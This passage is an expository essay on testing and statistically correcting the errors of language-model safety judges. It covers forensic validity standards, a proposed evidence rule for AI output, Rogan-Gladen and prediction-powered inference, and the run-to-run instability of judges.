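US officials have considered a similar standard for AI. Rule 702 already covers experts who rely on AI, but it leaves a gap when no expert testifies. In an abstract that appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, which no evidence rule squarely prevents.

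The advisory committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence but did not send it forward. As Furman explains, the new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably. The accompanying draft note allows exceptions, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". Under the note, courts should usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain, but an expert could overcome this problem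 with validation studies that show a low error rate. This is very close to the council's reasoning about examiners. The note would also have courts consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the tests resembled the case at hand.

The rule may never take effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium that the committee scheduled for October 2026 to examine whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if adopted, the rule would govern evidence at trial, and most safety evaluations are never used in court.

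### Applying the design to a judge

PCAST wrote its criteria for people who compare physical traces, so applying them to model-based judges is an analogy. Most parts of the forensic setting have a clear counterpart in model-based judging.

| Forensic testing | Testing a judge |
|---|---|
| Examiner | A particular version of a language model |
| Method | The prompt, rubric, settings and threshold |
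| Item | A request and the tested model's output |
| Known truth | A label that does not depend on the judge |
| Casework | The outputs the judge labels in a real evaluation |
| Blind proficiency test | Outputs with known labels, mixed into a real evaluation |

For the purposes of testing, a model-based judge is much more like a fingerprint examiner than an objective method such as a simple DNA test, even though a computer runs it. If the rubric is whether an answer gives "meaningful help" to a criminal, the result depends on the model's interpretation of "meaningful", and researchers cannot check that interpretation step by step as they can the DNA test.

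A forensic study needs many examiners because many people will use the method, and a court then needs further evidence about the examiner who handled the case. In a safety evaluation, a single judge model often labels every output, so testing that model covers both the method and the examiner, without the need for 173 examiners. A study needs more models only if it makes a claim about the rubric, such as that it works with any recent language model.

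Tests of judges can also use closed sets. If testers show a judge two outputs and ask which is harmful, the judge can choose the worse one without deciding whether either is harmful. A good score on that task is weak evidence of how the judge will label single outputs, many of which will be safe. Putting several outputs in one prompt can cause a similar problem, because the judge can compare them.

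Blinding means that the prompt should not contain anything that reveals the right label, such as a file name or a note that the output came from an attacked model. The human annotators should not see the judge's verdicts either, and those for *SARSteer* did not. Blinding can also fail if the judge's training data included the test items and their labels.

This conflicts with the council's call for openness. Organisers of forensic studies can publish their test problems afterwards and fire more bullets to make new ones for the next study. But developers may train the next judge on anything published online, so a public test set becomes less trustworthy with each generation of models. Testers could publish some items and let outside researchers inspect the rest privately, though this makes the results harder for everyone else to check.

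Current practice probably falls furthest short of the forensic standard on independence. Choi and colleagues validated the judge for their own benchmark, and *HarmBench* and *StrongREJECT* also validated their own judges. Even in good faith, people who write a rubric tend to label borderline outputs according to their own understanding of it, and they can revise the judge's prompt until the agreement looks good. A separate group, working from a plan fixed in advance, would be less likely to do either. Mu's study is closer to the standard because it tested judges that other researchers had published.

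### What is easier and what is harder

The test is much easier to run on a model judge than on forensic examiners. Monson and colleagues fired 28,250 test shots for their research programme, then relied on examiners to work through packets sent by post. A model judge can label thousands of outputs without fatigue, and testers can repeat the whole study whenever they change the prompt. Repeating it also shows whether the judge gives the same verdict twice, although it can give the same wrong verdict both times.

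Blind proficiency testing is also simple for model-based judges, though in 2016 the council thought it unrealistic to require of forensic laboratories. Evaluators can add a few hundred outputs with known labels to each run, in the same format as the rest, and report how many the judge got wrong. This would give them an error rate from the same run as the headline figure.

The correct answers are harder to establish for AI outputs than for bullets. Monson and colleagues knew which gun had fired each bullet because they had kept track of every shot. Testers have no comparable record to settle whether a paragraph about explosives gives dangerous help, and experts may disagree about it. Testers can do better with untrue outputs, especially in mathematics, where they can take a correct solution and change one step. They could also create harmful outputs with known faults, for example by changing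 a safe dose of a medicine to a lethal one. Testers would then be certain of the labels, but planted faults are less realistic and may be easier to spot than the ones models produce by themselves.

Rare harms make a judge's false negative rate harder to measure, because testers need a sample of truly harmful outputs. If only 1% of outputs are harmful, people would have to read about 30,000 to find 300. Testers cannot use the judge to narrow the search, because they would never see the harmful outputs it misses. They can collect harmful outputs faster by deliberately attacking models, but the error rate measured on those outputs may not hold for ordinary traffic.

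Labeling takes a modest amount of time once testers have suitable outputs. With 300 independent harmful outputs and 300 safe ones, a judge that made no errors would have an upper bound of 1% on both error rates. One missed harmful output would raise the bound on false negatives to about 1.6%. At two minutes per output, three experts could each label all 600 in 20 hours. That is 60 hours in total, compared with 1,900 hours for every response in *XL-SafetyBench*. A bound of 0.1% would require 3,000 outputs of each kind and a total of about 600 hours from the same three experts. A large AI company could afford this for a judge that it uses in every release.

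## The case for measuring a judge's errors and correcting for them

Most safety evaluations need only a rate, such as the share of a model's outputs that are harmful, so the judge doesn't have to be right about every output. Some statisticians therefore argue that a judge can make many errors and still be useful, as long as evaluators measure the errors and correct the result for them.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out how to correct for a screening test's errors when estimating how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to model-based judges.

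### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags, or one minus the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of truly acceptable outputs that it passes, or one minus the false positive rate.

Every flag is either a correct flag on a harmful output or a wrong flag on an acceptable one. The law of total probability adds the two together:

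flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate.

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the flags that the judge would raise even if every output were acceptable. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge. It is 0 for a judge that flags harmful and acceptable outputs at the same rate, and no correction is possible in that case.

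The equations also show that the uncorrected flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + FNR) and too low when it is above. For a judge with a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 10%, the dividing line is about 29%.

A judge's errors also shrink the differences between results, because J multiplies the true rate. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, correction would raise the figure for past-tense requests from 84.4% to about 97% and lower the figure for requests about the future from 42.8% to about 41%, if the judge's error rates were the same for both. The gap would grow from 42 percentage points to 57, which would strengthen the paper's main finding.

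### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Suppose a judge flags 5% of 10,000 outputs. Evaluators have tested it on 200 harmful and 200 acceptable outputs, and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%. The corrected rate is

(0.05 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.86 = 1.2%.

The raw figure is more than four times too high. But the correction relies on estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which have errors of their own. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

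variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here p is the flagged rate among n outputs, θ is the corrected rate, Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled acceptable and harmful outputs. Lee and colleagues use "positive" to mean a correct answer, so their sensitivity and specificity are swapped relative to the definitions here, but the formula has the same form.

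| Source of uncertainty | Contribution to the numerator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of verdicts (10,000) | 0.0000048 | 2.5% |
| Estimate of specificity (200 labels) | 0.0001876 | 97.5% |
| Estimate of sensitivity (200 labels) | 0.0000001 | less than 0.1% |

The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 4.3%. The calculated lower limit is negative, so it is set to 0 because a rate cannot be negative. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a few imaginary results to each count to make the interval more reliable in small samples, which gives about 0 to 3.9%. With either interval, the evaluator cannot rule out that the model produced almost nothing harmful, or that it produced three times the estimated amount.

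Specificity affects the corrected rate more than sensitivity does because almost all the outputs are acceptable. If the judge had passed two more of the 200 acceptable outputs, its specificity would be 97% and the corrected rate would be 2.3%. If it had passed two fewer, the corrected rate would be zero. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would only raise the corrected rate from 1.2% to 1.3%.

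An evaluator who wants a narrower interval should therefore label a larger number of acceptable outputs. The next table keeps the 200 harmful outputs and changes only the number of acceptable ones.

| Labelled acceptable outputs | 95% margin around 1.2% |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±3.2 points |
| 500 | ±2.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.5 points |
| 1,770 | ±1.2 points (just enough to exclude zero) |
| 2,600 | ±1.0 point |
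| Unlimited | ±0.5 points |

Acceptable outputs are at least easy to find when harm is rare. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten acceptable and ten harmful outputs, and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two kinds. In this example, their rule would assign about 370 of the 400 labels to acceptable outputs and 30 to harmful ones, which would reduce the margin from 3.2 points to 2.4 without adding labels.

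In simulations with a judge whose error rates were 30% and 10%, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected figure almost never did. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

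### When human labels alone do better

Evaluators who can afford 400 human labels could use them on a random sample of the outputs and ignore the judge. In the example above, this would give a margin of about ±1.1 points, a third of the margin from using the judge and correcting for its errors.

Lee and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming unlimited verdicts, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, and human labels on a large random sample of outputs.

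| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates for which the corrected judge beats human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 85% or lower | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 96% | 5% to 95% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

As a rough rule for accurate judges, harmful outputs must be more common than the judge's errors. Ordinary traffic usually doesn't meet this condition, but jailbreak tests often do because models may comply with a large share of the requests.

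The comparison is a little unfair to the correction, because evaluators may be able to reuse the judge's error rates. Once they have measured its sensitivity and specificity, they can correct its results for ten models without new labels, whereas the human-only method needs a new sample for each model. Needing fewer labels is probably the best argument for Rogan-Gladen, but it depends on the judge having the same error rates on all ten models.

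### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs, and evaluators calculate by how much the judge overcounts or undercounts harm in that sample. They then subtract the difference from the flagged rate among the remaining outputs:

estimate = flagged rate in the rest − (flagged rate in the sample − human-labelled rate in the sample).

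For example, suppose the judge flags 5% of 10,000 outputs and 22 of a separate sample of 400, and people find that 6 of the 400 are harmful. The judge has overcounted by 16 outputs in the sample, or 4 percentage points, so PPI lowers the estimate from 5% to 1%. The human labels alone would give 1.5%. PPI gives a lower figure because the judge flagged 5.5% of the sample but only 5% of the larger set, which suggests that the sample also had a slightly higher rate of harmful outputs.

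If the judge is poor, subtracting its errors adds more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human-labelled rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. Evaluators choose the λ that minimizes the variance, so in large samples PPI++ should never do worse than human labels alone.

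Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing, if the labelled outputs are a random sample. They also proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no standard method can beat PPI++ in large samples under the same conditions. The table below applies their formulas and Lee and colleagues' formula to the judge from the worked example. Each method uses 10,000 verdicts and 400 human labels, except the third, which uses only the labels.

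| Method | 95% margin if 1.2% are harmful | 95% margin if 40% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen (200 labels of each kind) | ±3.16 points | ±2.93 points |
| PPI | ±1.99 points | ±2.65 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.05 points | ±4.80 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.96 points | ±2.53 points |

The margins for rare harm are approximate, because a random sample of 400 would contain only about five harmful outputs. Still, they show how much a judge's value depends on the base rate. The judge's 10,000 verdicts improve the estimate as much as about 1,000 extra human labels would when 40% of outputs are harmful, but only as much as about 80 would when 1.2% are.

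Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treated 10% of the votes, between 41 and 49 per comparison, as the human labels. In some comparisons, the 90% interval around the uncorrected figure never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals had about the right coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost useless. But the standard formula would give an interval of about 23 to 26 points from the same human labels without any judge. The judges therefore don't seem to have helped, and in several comparisons they were only slightly better than guessing.

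Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen, because PPI needs a random sample from the outputs under evaluation. If evaluators use older labels, or deliberately collect extra harmful outputs, the base rate in the labelled set will differ from the true one and PPI's estimate will be biased. Rogan-Gladen remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The choice therefore depends mostly on where the labels come from, and evaluators with a fresh random sample have little reason to use anything other than PPI++.

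### Testing whether a model meets a limit

A developer may not need to know the exact rate of harmful outputs, only whether it is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a hypothesis test for this. The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge's verdicts give strong evidence against that.

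The first step is to convert the limit on true failures into a limit on flags by substituting the true-failure limit for the true rate in the equation for the flagged rate.

The second step is to lower this limit to allow for chance, so that evaluators certify an unsafe model no more than, say, 5% of the time. The reduction depends on the number of verdicts and on how precisely evaluators have measured the judge's two error rates. The test is stricter when there are few human labels.

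With the judge from the worked example and a limit of 2% harmful outputs, a model exactly at the limit would have 5.7% of its outputs flagged. Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates lowers the passing mark to about 3.5%. The tested model had 5% flagged, so it fails. A model that never produced anything harmful would probably fail too, since the judge would wrongly flag about 4% of its outputs.

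If the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly, the passing mark would be about 5.3% and the same model would pass. Feng and colleagues call the power a test loses by estimating these rates the "oracle gap". They prove that the gap always exists, though more labels make it smaller.

Their test beats one based on human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough for the given limit and model. For a 2% limit and a model with a true failure rate of 1.2%, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate below about 0.6%. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers from the small model Alpaca-7B, the new test did better than human labels alone with good judges and worse with poor ones. Tests based on PPI usually did better than the new test, but no practical method matched the ideal test. Feng and colleagues argue that their approach is worth some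 loss of power because it shows evaluators why a judge is inadequate, which can help them choose a better one.

The limit on false certification is only approximate. Feng and colleagues describe it as a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the number of verdicts and labels grows. Part of that term depends on the number of labelled failures. A random sample of 400 outputs with a 1.2% failure rate would contain about five, so the true risk of certifying an unsafe model could be noticeably above 5%. They acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest exact methods as a future improvement. They also warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and test a model, because the judge that scores best on those labels may do so partly by chance.

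### Using limits on how bad a judge can be

Much of the oracle gap comes from treating every possible error rate as equally plausible when labels are scarce. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the gap by considering only error rates within certain bounds. Within those bounds, they look for the combination of true rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that best explains both the human labels and the judge's verdicts.

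The bounds can come from earlier knowledge of the judge, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues calculate them from the human labels, as the range that has a 75% probability of containing the error rate. If people label 395 acceptable outputs and the judge has wrongly flagged 16 of them, the bounds on the false positive rate are about 3.1% and 5.5%. More labels narrow the range.

This introduces some bias, since the true error rate will sometimes lie outside the bounds, but it makes the estimate vary less between samples. Shen and colleagues show that the tradeoff is worthwhile only when there are few labels, because variance shrinks as the sample grows while bias from wrong bounds remains. When failures are rare, a mistake about the false positive rate distorts the estimate far more than one about sensitivity, by a factor of about 85 when the true failure rate is 1.2%.

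In theory, the benefit of a judge also depends heavily on how precisely its error rates are known. In the worked example, if evaluators knew both error rates exactly, 400 random human labels would be as informative as about 2,200 labels without a judge. If they have to estimate the error rates from those same 400 labels, the equivalent is only about 480.

The practical gains are much smaller than that. On toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. A version that groups the outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to 30%. It works only if the judge's confidence is related to its accuracy, which was not true of the judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. The mathematical analysis covers only fixed values for the error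 rates, so the evidence for bounds calculated from the labels is experimental.

### Modelling where the errors come from

All the methods so far summarise a judge by one or two average error rates. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute instead model how a judge's scores depend on what it is grading. In Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a typical model is

tendency to score highly = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the tested model + effect of that grader on that model.

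The grader can be a person or a judge. A second step converts the tendency into a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. The last term is the most useful for safety evaluations because it can show whether a judge favours outputs from its own model family. Choi and colleagues could have used it to check whether GPT-5.2 was lenient towards GPT-5.4. Researchers can add other terms, such as the length of the output or the question it answers.

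The models are Bayesian, so they produce a range of plausible values for each effect, with a probability for each value. UK AISI recommends this approach because evaluation data are often noisy or limited. It also lets researchers treat graders as members of a group, so the estimate for a human who has graded only a few outputs is based partly on how other people grade.

One example shows why this is more informative than an agreement figure. Several graders scored the same answers, and the usual measure of agreement was below zero, which is worse than chance. According to the model, people gave higher scores than the judges did across the board. After Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency, agreement rose substantially. An evaluator can correct for a consistent difference like this, whereas random disagreement would be a reason to find another judge.

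The method assumes that human scores are the right reference and that the chosen terms capture the important differences. If a judge is lenient towards polite refusals and nobody includes a term for them, the model won't detect that leniency. All of the examples use simulated data with biases that the researchers added themselves. They show that the models can recover known biases, but they don't show that the method needs fewer labels than human grading or gives a more accurate rate than PPI++.

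### When almost every flag is wrong

A corrected rate does not identify which verdicts are wrong. In the worked example, an evaluator can calculate that about 105 of the 500 flags are right, but has to read all 500 to find them. This makes little difference to a published benchmark, but it matters a great deal if a company uses flags to block answers, suspend accounts or decide what to fix.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, by Rohlfs and colleagues, describes 21 judges that had this problem at the education company MagicSchool. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model confirmed 6% of them. The company then ran each judge on 2,482 invented test cases, for about 52,000 verdicts. The judges reported 4,002 failures, and 24 of those reports were correct, a precision of 0.6%.

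MagicSchool changed its rubrics and models rather than correcting the results, and it required repeated runs to agree before most judges could flag an output. If errors were independent across runs, requiring three runs to agree would cut a 4% false positive rate to less than 0.01% and a 90% sensitivity to 73%. In practice, both drops would be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its errors on the same output. After MagicSchool made its changes, 43 of the judges' 88 flags were correct, a precision of 49%.

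Statistical correction could have achieved little here. The 43 confirmed failures are about 0.08% of the verdicts, while the original judges wrongly flagged about 7.6%. Treating the 21 judges as one, evaluators would have needed about 400,000 human labels to measure the false positive rate precisely enough to distinguish 0.08% from zero. With the improved judges, they would need about 5,000, so improving the judge helps far more than improving the statistical correction when failures are very rare.

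The improvement is probably real but may be smaller than reported. The company adjusted the judges on the same test cases it used to measure the result, so the judges may do worse on new ones. It also checked the first set of flags partly with fixed rules but the second set entirely by hand. The new judges caught all 570 deliberately obvious failures, but some judges were tested on only 12 of them, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 74%.

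### When error rates differ between models

Any faults in the human labels carry over into every correction, including disagreement among experts about what counts as harmful. Rogan-Gladen also works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled outputs and the new ones, and these rates often change with the model, the subject or the prompt. In an extreme case, a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's judge of factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate. Correcting the new figure with the old judge's error rates would have given a meaningless result.

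*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them for another. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma 3, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

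| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the mistake. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the assumed rates, so correcting a weak judge's verdicts is especially risky. The narrow interval made the result look reliable, but it accounted only for chance, not for the possibility that the error rates were wrong for one of the models. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead.

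Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. That check would have given a clear warning for the biology questions, but it is less useful for close comparisons. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 8.9 points.

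If the check fails, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the method with the most favourable result. The check also requires human labels for every model in the comparison, at least until evaluators have shown that the judge treats those models alike. Avoiding those labels was the main reason to share error rates.

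## The case that error rates mean little without a fixed method

Evaluators can correct for a judge's errors only if they measured the errors of the same judge that labels the new outputs. Forensic psychologists have raised a similar problem about human experts. If each examiner uses their own method, the examiners' average error rate does not show which method is reliable.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) make this argument about fingerprint examiners in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*. They accept that examiners can be very accurate, but deny that this shows fingerprint examination is a valid method.

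### Accuracy without a method

In 2016 PCAST concluded from two black-box studies that fingerprint analysis had foundational validity. Quigley-McBride and Blackall think this was premature. They distinguish accuracy, which is how often people get the right answer, from foundational validity, which is a property of a defined method that other people can follow and test.

Most fingerprint examiners follow a procedure called ACE-V. They analyse the print from the crime scene, compare it with a known print, evaluate whether both came from the same finger, and have a second examiner verify the result. ACE-V fixes the order of these steps, but not the number or type of features that must match, or whether the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. Two examiners can therefore both follow ACE-V while applying quite different thresholds.

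Across studies, false positive rates range from below 1% to above 18%. The difficulty of the prints explains some of this range, but nobody knows how much comes from the examiners' procedures. A laboratory therefore cannot learn from these studies what its staff should do to achieve the lower rate.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall also distinguish a method's performance from an examiner's conformance to it. If the method sets no thresholds, nobody can check the examiner's conformance, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the examiner caused a mistake.

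An average error rate is still useful without a defined method, because it is the expected error rate of an examiner picked at random from those tested. A court with no other information should trust a field with a 0.1% error rate more than one with an 18% rate. But courts hear from particular examiners, whose error rates may differ from the average, and the average may no longer hold if training or laboratory rules change.

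### What eyewitness research did differently

Eyewitnesses are much less accurate than fingerprint examiners. Even when police follow the recommended procedures, about a third of real witnesses pick out someone known to be innocent. Quigley-McBride and Blackall still rate eyewitness identification higher than fingerprint examination on foundational validity, because researchers have tested specific procedures for it. For example, police should show the suspect among five people known to be innocent, and the officer running the lineup should not know which one is the suspect.

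By 2020, the field's main scientific review had made nine recommendations and cited 145 experiments. Researchers had also withdrawn some earlier advice. They once told police to warn witnesses that the culprit's appearance might have changed, then found that the warning increased false identifications but not correct ones. They could discover this because the warning was a defined step that they could include or leave out.

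Quigley-McBride and Blackall therefore see foundational validity as a continuum. A field moves along it as studies show which procedures work, under what conditions and why, and both small experiments and large black-box studies count. This is a sensible account of how evidence accumulates, but it is less helpful to a court deciding whether to admit a fingerprint or a company deciding whether to release a model, because it sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough.

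### The same examiner, seven months later

A well-defined method should be both repeatable and reproducible. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues measured both in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012). They retested 72 of the 169 examiners from their earlier accuracy study after about seven months. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints that they had already compared, but was not told this. The researchers deliberately included pairs that the examiner had got wrong.

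| First decision | Same examiner repeats it | Another examiner reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Match, easy or medium pair | 92% | 85% |
| Match, difficult pair | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion, easy or medium pair | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion, difficult pair | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong exclusion of a true match | 30% | 19% |

In most changes, either the original or the new decision was that the prints did not support a conclusion. Of 265 correct matches, 20 changed to that decision and 9 became wrong exclusions. None of the four false matches that the researchers retested happened again.

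These results only partly support Quigley-McBride and Blackall. On pairs from different fingers, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. If they disagreed with each other mainly because each had a private standard, they would be consistent with themselves. Much of the variation seems to come from borderline prints. Wrong exclusions fit their argument better, because some examiners made many more of them than others.

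In fingerprint laboratories, a second look catches most mistakes because few errors are repeated. Model-based judges repeat more of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports results from running judges several times to choose the better of two answers. For Qwen3-family judges, the correlation between errors on different runs was at least 0.94, which implies that a second run repeats at least 94% of the first run's errors. The equivalent figure for MiniMax-family judges was at least 66%.

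A judge can also give the same wrong mark every time. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark each school science answer correct or incorrect ten times. Among the answers on which all ten runs agreed, 19% of the marks were wrong.

### What counts as one judge

For a model-based judge, the method includes everything that can affect the verdict: the model version, the prompt, the rubric, the sampling settings, the threshold, and the parser (the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's reply). Changing any of these creates a new judge, whose error rates are unknown until someone tests it.

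Even the parser can greatly affect measured error rates. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict because they ran past the length limit. After Ayyagari required a structured format, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable. Yang and colleagues had a worse problem when they let pairs of judges debate. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points, but their code had counted unreadable first replies as votes for answer A without recording how often, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

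The choice of labels also affects measured accuracy. The judge that Deng and colleagues tested was right 76% of the time with two labels and 57% with five. Five labels are harder for anyone to apply, so a judge's accuracy on one scale is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

A rubric alone is closer to ACE-V than to a complete method. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, five models applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models to 5,000 real-world scenarios. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. An evaluator who publishes the rubric but not the model therefore leaves out much of what determines the verdict.

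### Changes between runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Earlier studies cited by *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges comparing two answers changed their verdict between runs 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time on 28% of questions.

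Setting the temperature to 0 should in principle remove randomness from a judge's verdicts. Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, tested this by running each of four judges ten times on the same pairs of answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. The flip rate is the chance that two runs on the same pair give different verdicts.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard questions | Flip rate, AlpacaEval questions |
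|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Ayyagari suspects the flips come from how cloud services process many requests together, which can slightly change the results of the arithmetic, but did not test this. The flips were concentrated on a minority of questions. Gemini gave the same verdict in every run on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on the rest any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

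This has little effect on a rate based on many outputs. If the flips on different outputs are independent, a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts on n outputs with an average flip rate f will produce a flagged rate that varies between runs with a standard deviation of

√(f / 2n).

If a judge flips 5% of its verdicts between runs, its average score over 1,000 outputs varies by half a percentage point. Gemini's top five models were accordingly the same in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three changed in more than half the comparisons between runs. A flip matters most when a single verdict has consequences, such as suspending an account.

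These flip rates all come from comparisons of two answers, so the rates for verdicts on harm could be higher or lower.

### New versions and new prompts

Updating the judge model can distort results more than rerunning it, because the errors may all move in the same direction. The vendor upgrade that made MagicSchool's pass rate collapse was an extreme case, and Ayyagari found a milder one. On the same set of answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average score of 8.33 out of 10 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, gave 7.64. With a pass mark of 8, more answers would probably have failed under Sonnet 4.6.

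Some updates have little effect on a judge's accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared four successive MiniMax releases and found that accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points from one to the next, which was within the range of chance. However, a judge can become more lenient while its accuracy stays the same. A larger model is not always more accurate, either. The largest Qwen3 judge was 21 points more accurate than the smallest on one dataset and 6 points less accurate on another.

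Prompt wording causes similar problems. In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) list it among the main reasons that judges apply rubrics unreliably, and propose locking the rubric. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) recommends choosing the model and prompt together. It tests each combination for readable output, then correct verdicts, then stability across prompts, and drops those that fail at each step.

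### One rule at a time or all at once

The most detailed evidence on how a prompt changes a judge's behavior comes from *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton University. They examined whether judges apply a rule the same way when it appears alone and when it appears in a long list.

The researchers used 57 short rules based on OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Six judges assessed 500 conversations, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the AI's response broke the rules. Each judge saw the whole list in one request, and then each rule in a separate request. They repeated every request five times.

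A response that breaks any rule also breaks the ruleset. With "yes" counted as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, a consistent judge should therefore satisfy

verdict on the ruleset = highest verdict on any single rule.

The inconsistency rate is the share of conversations for which this fails. It was roughly 10% to 30% with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57 rules.

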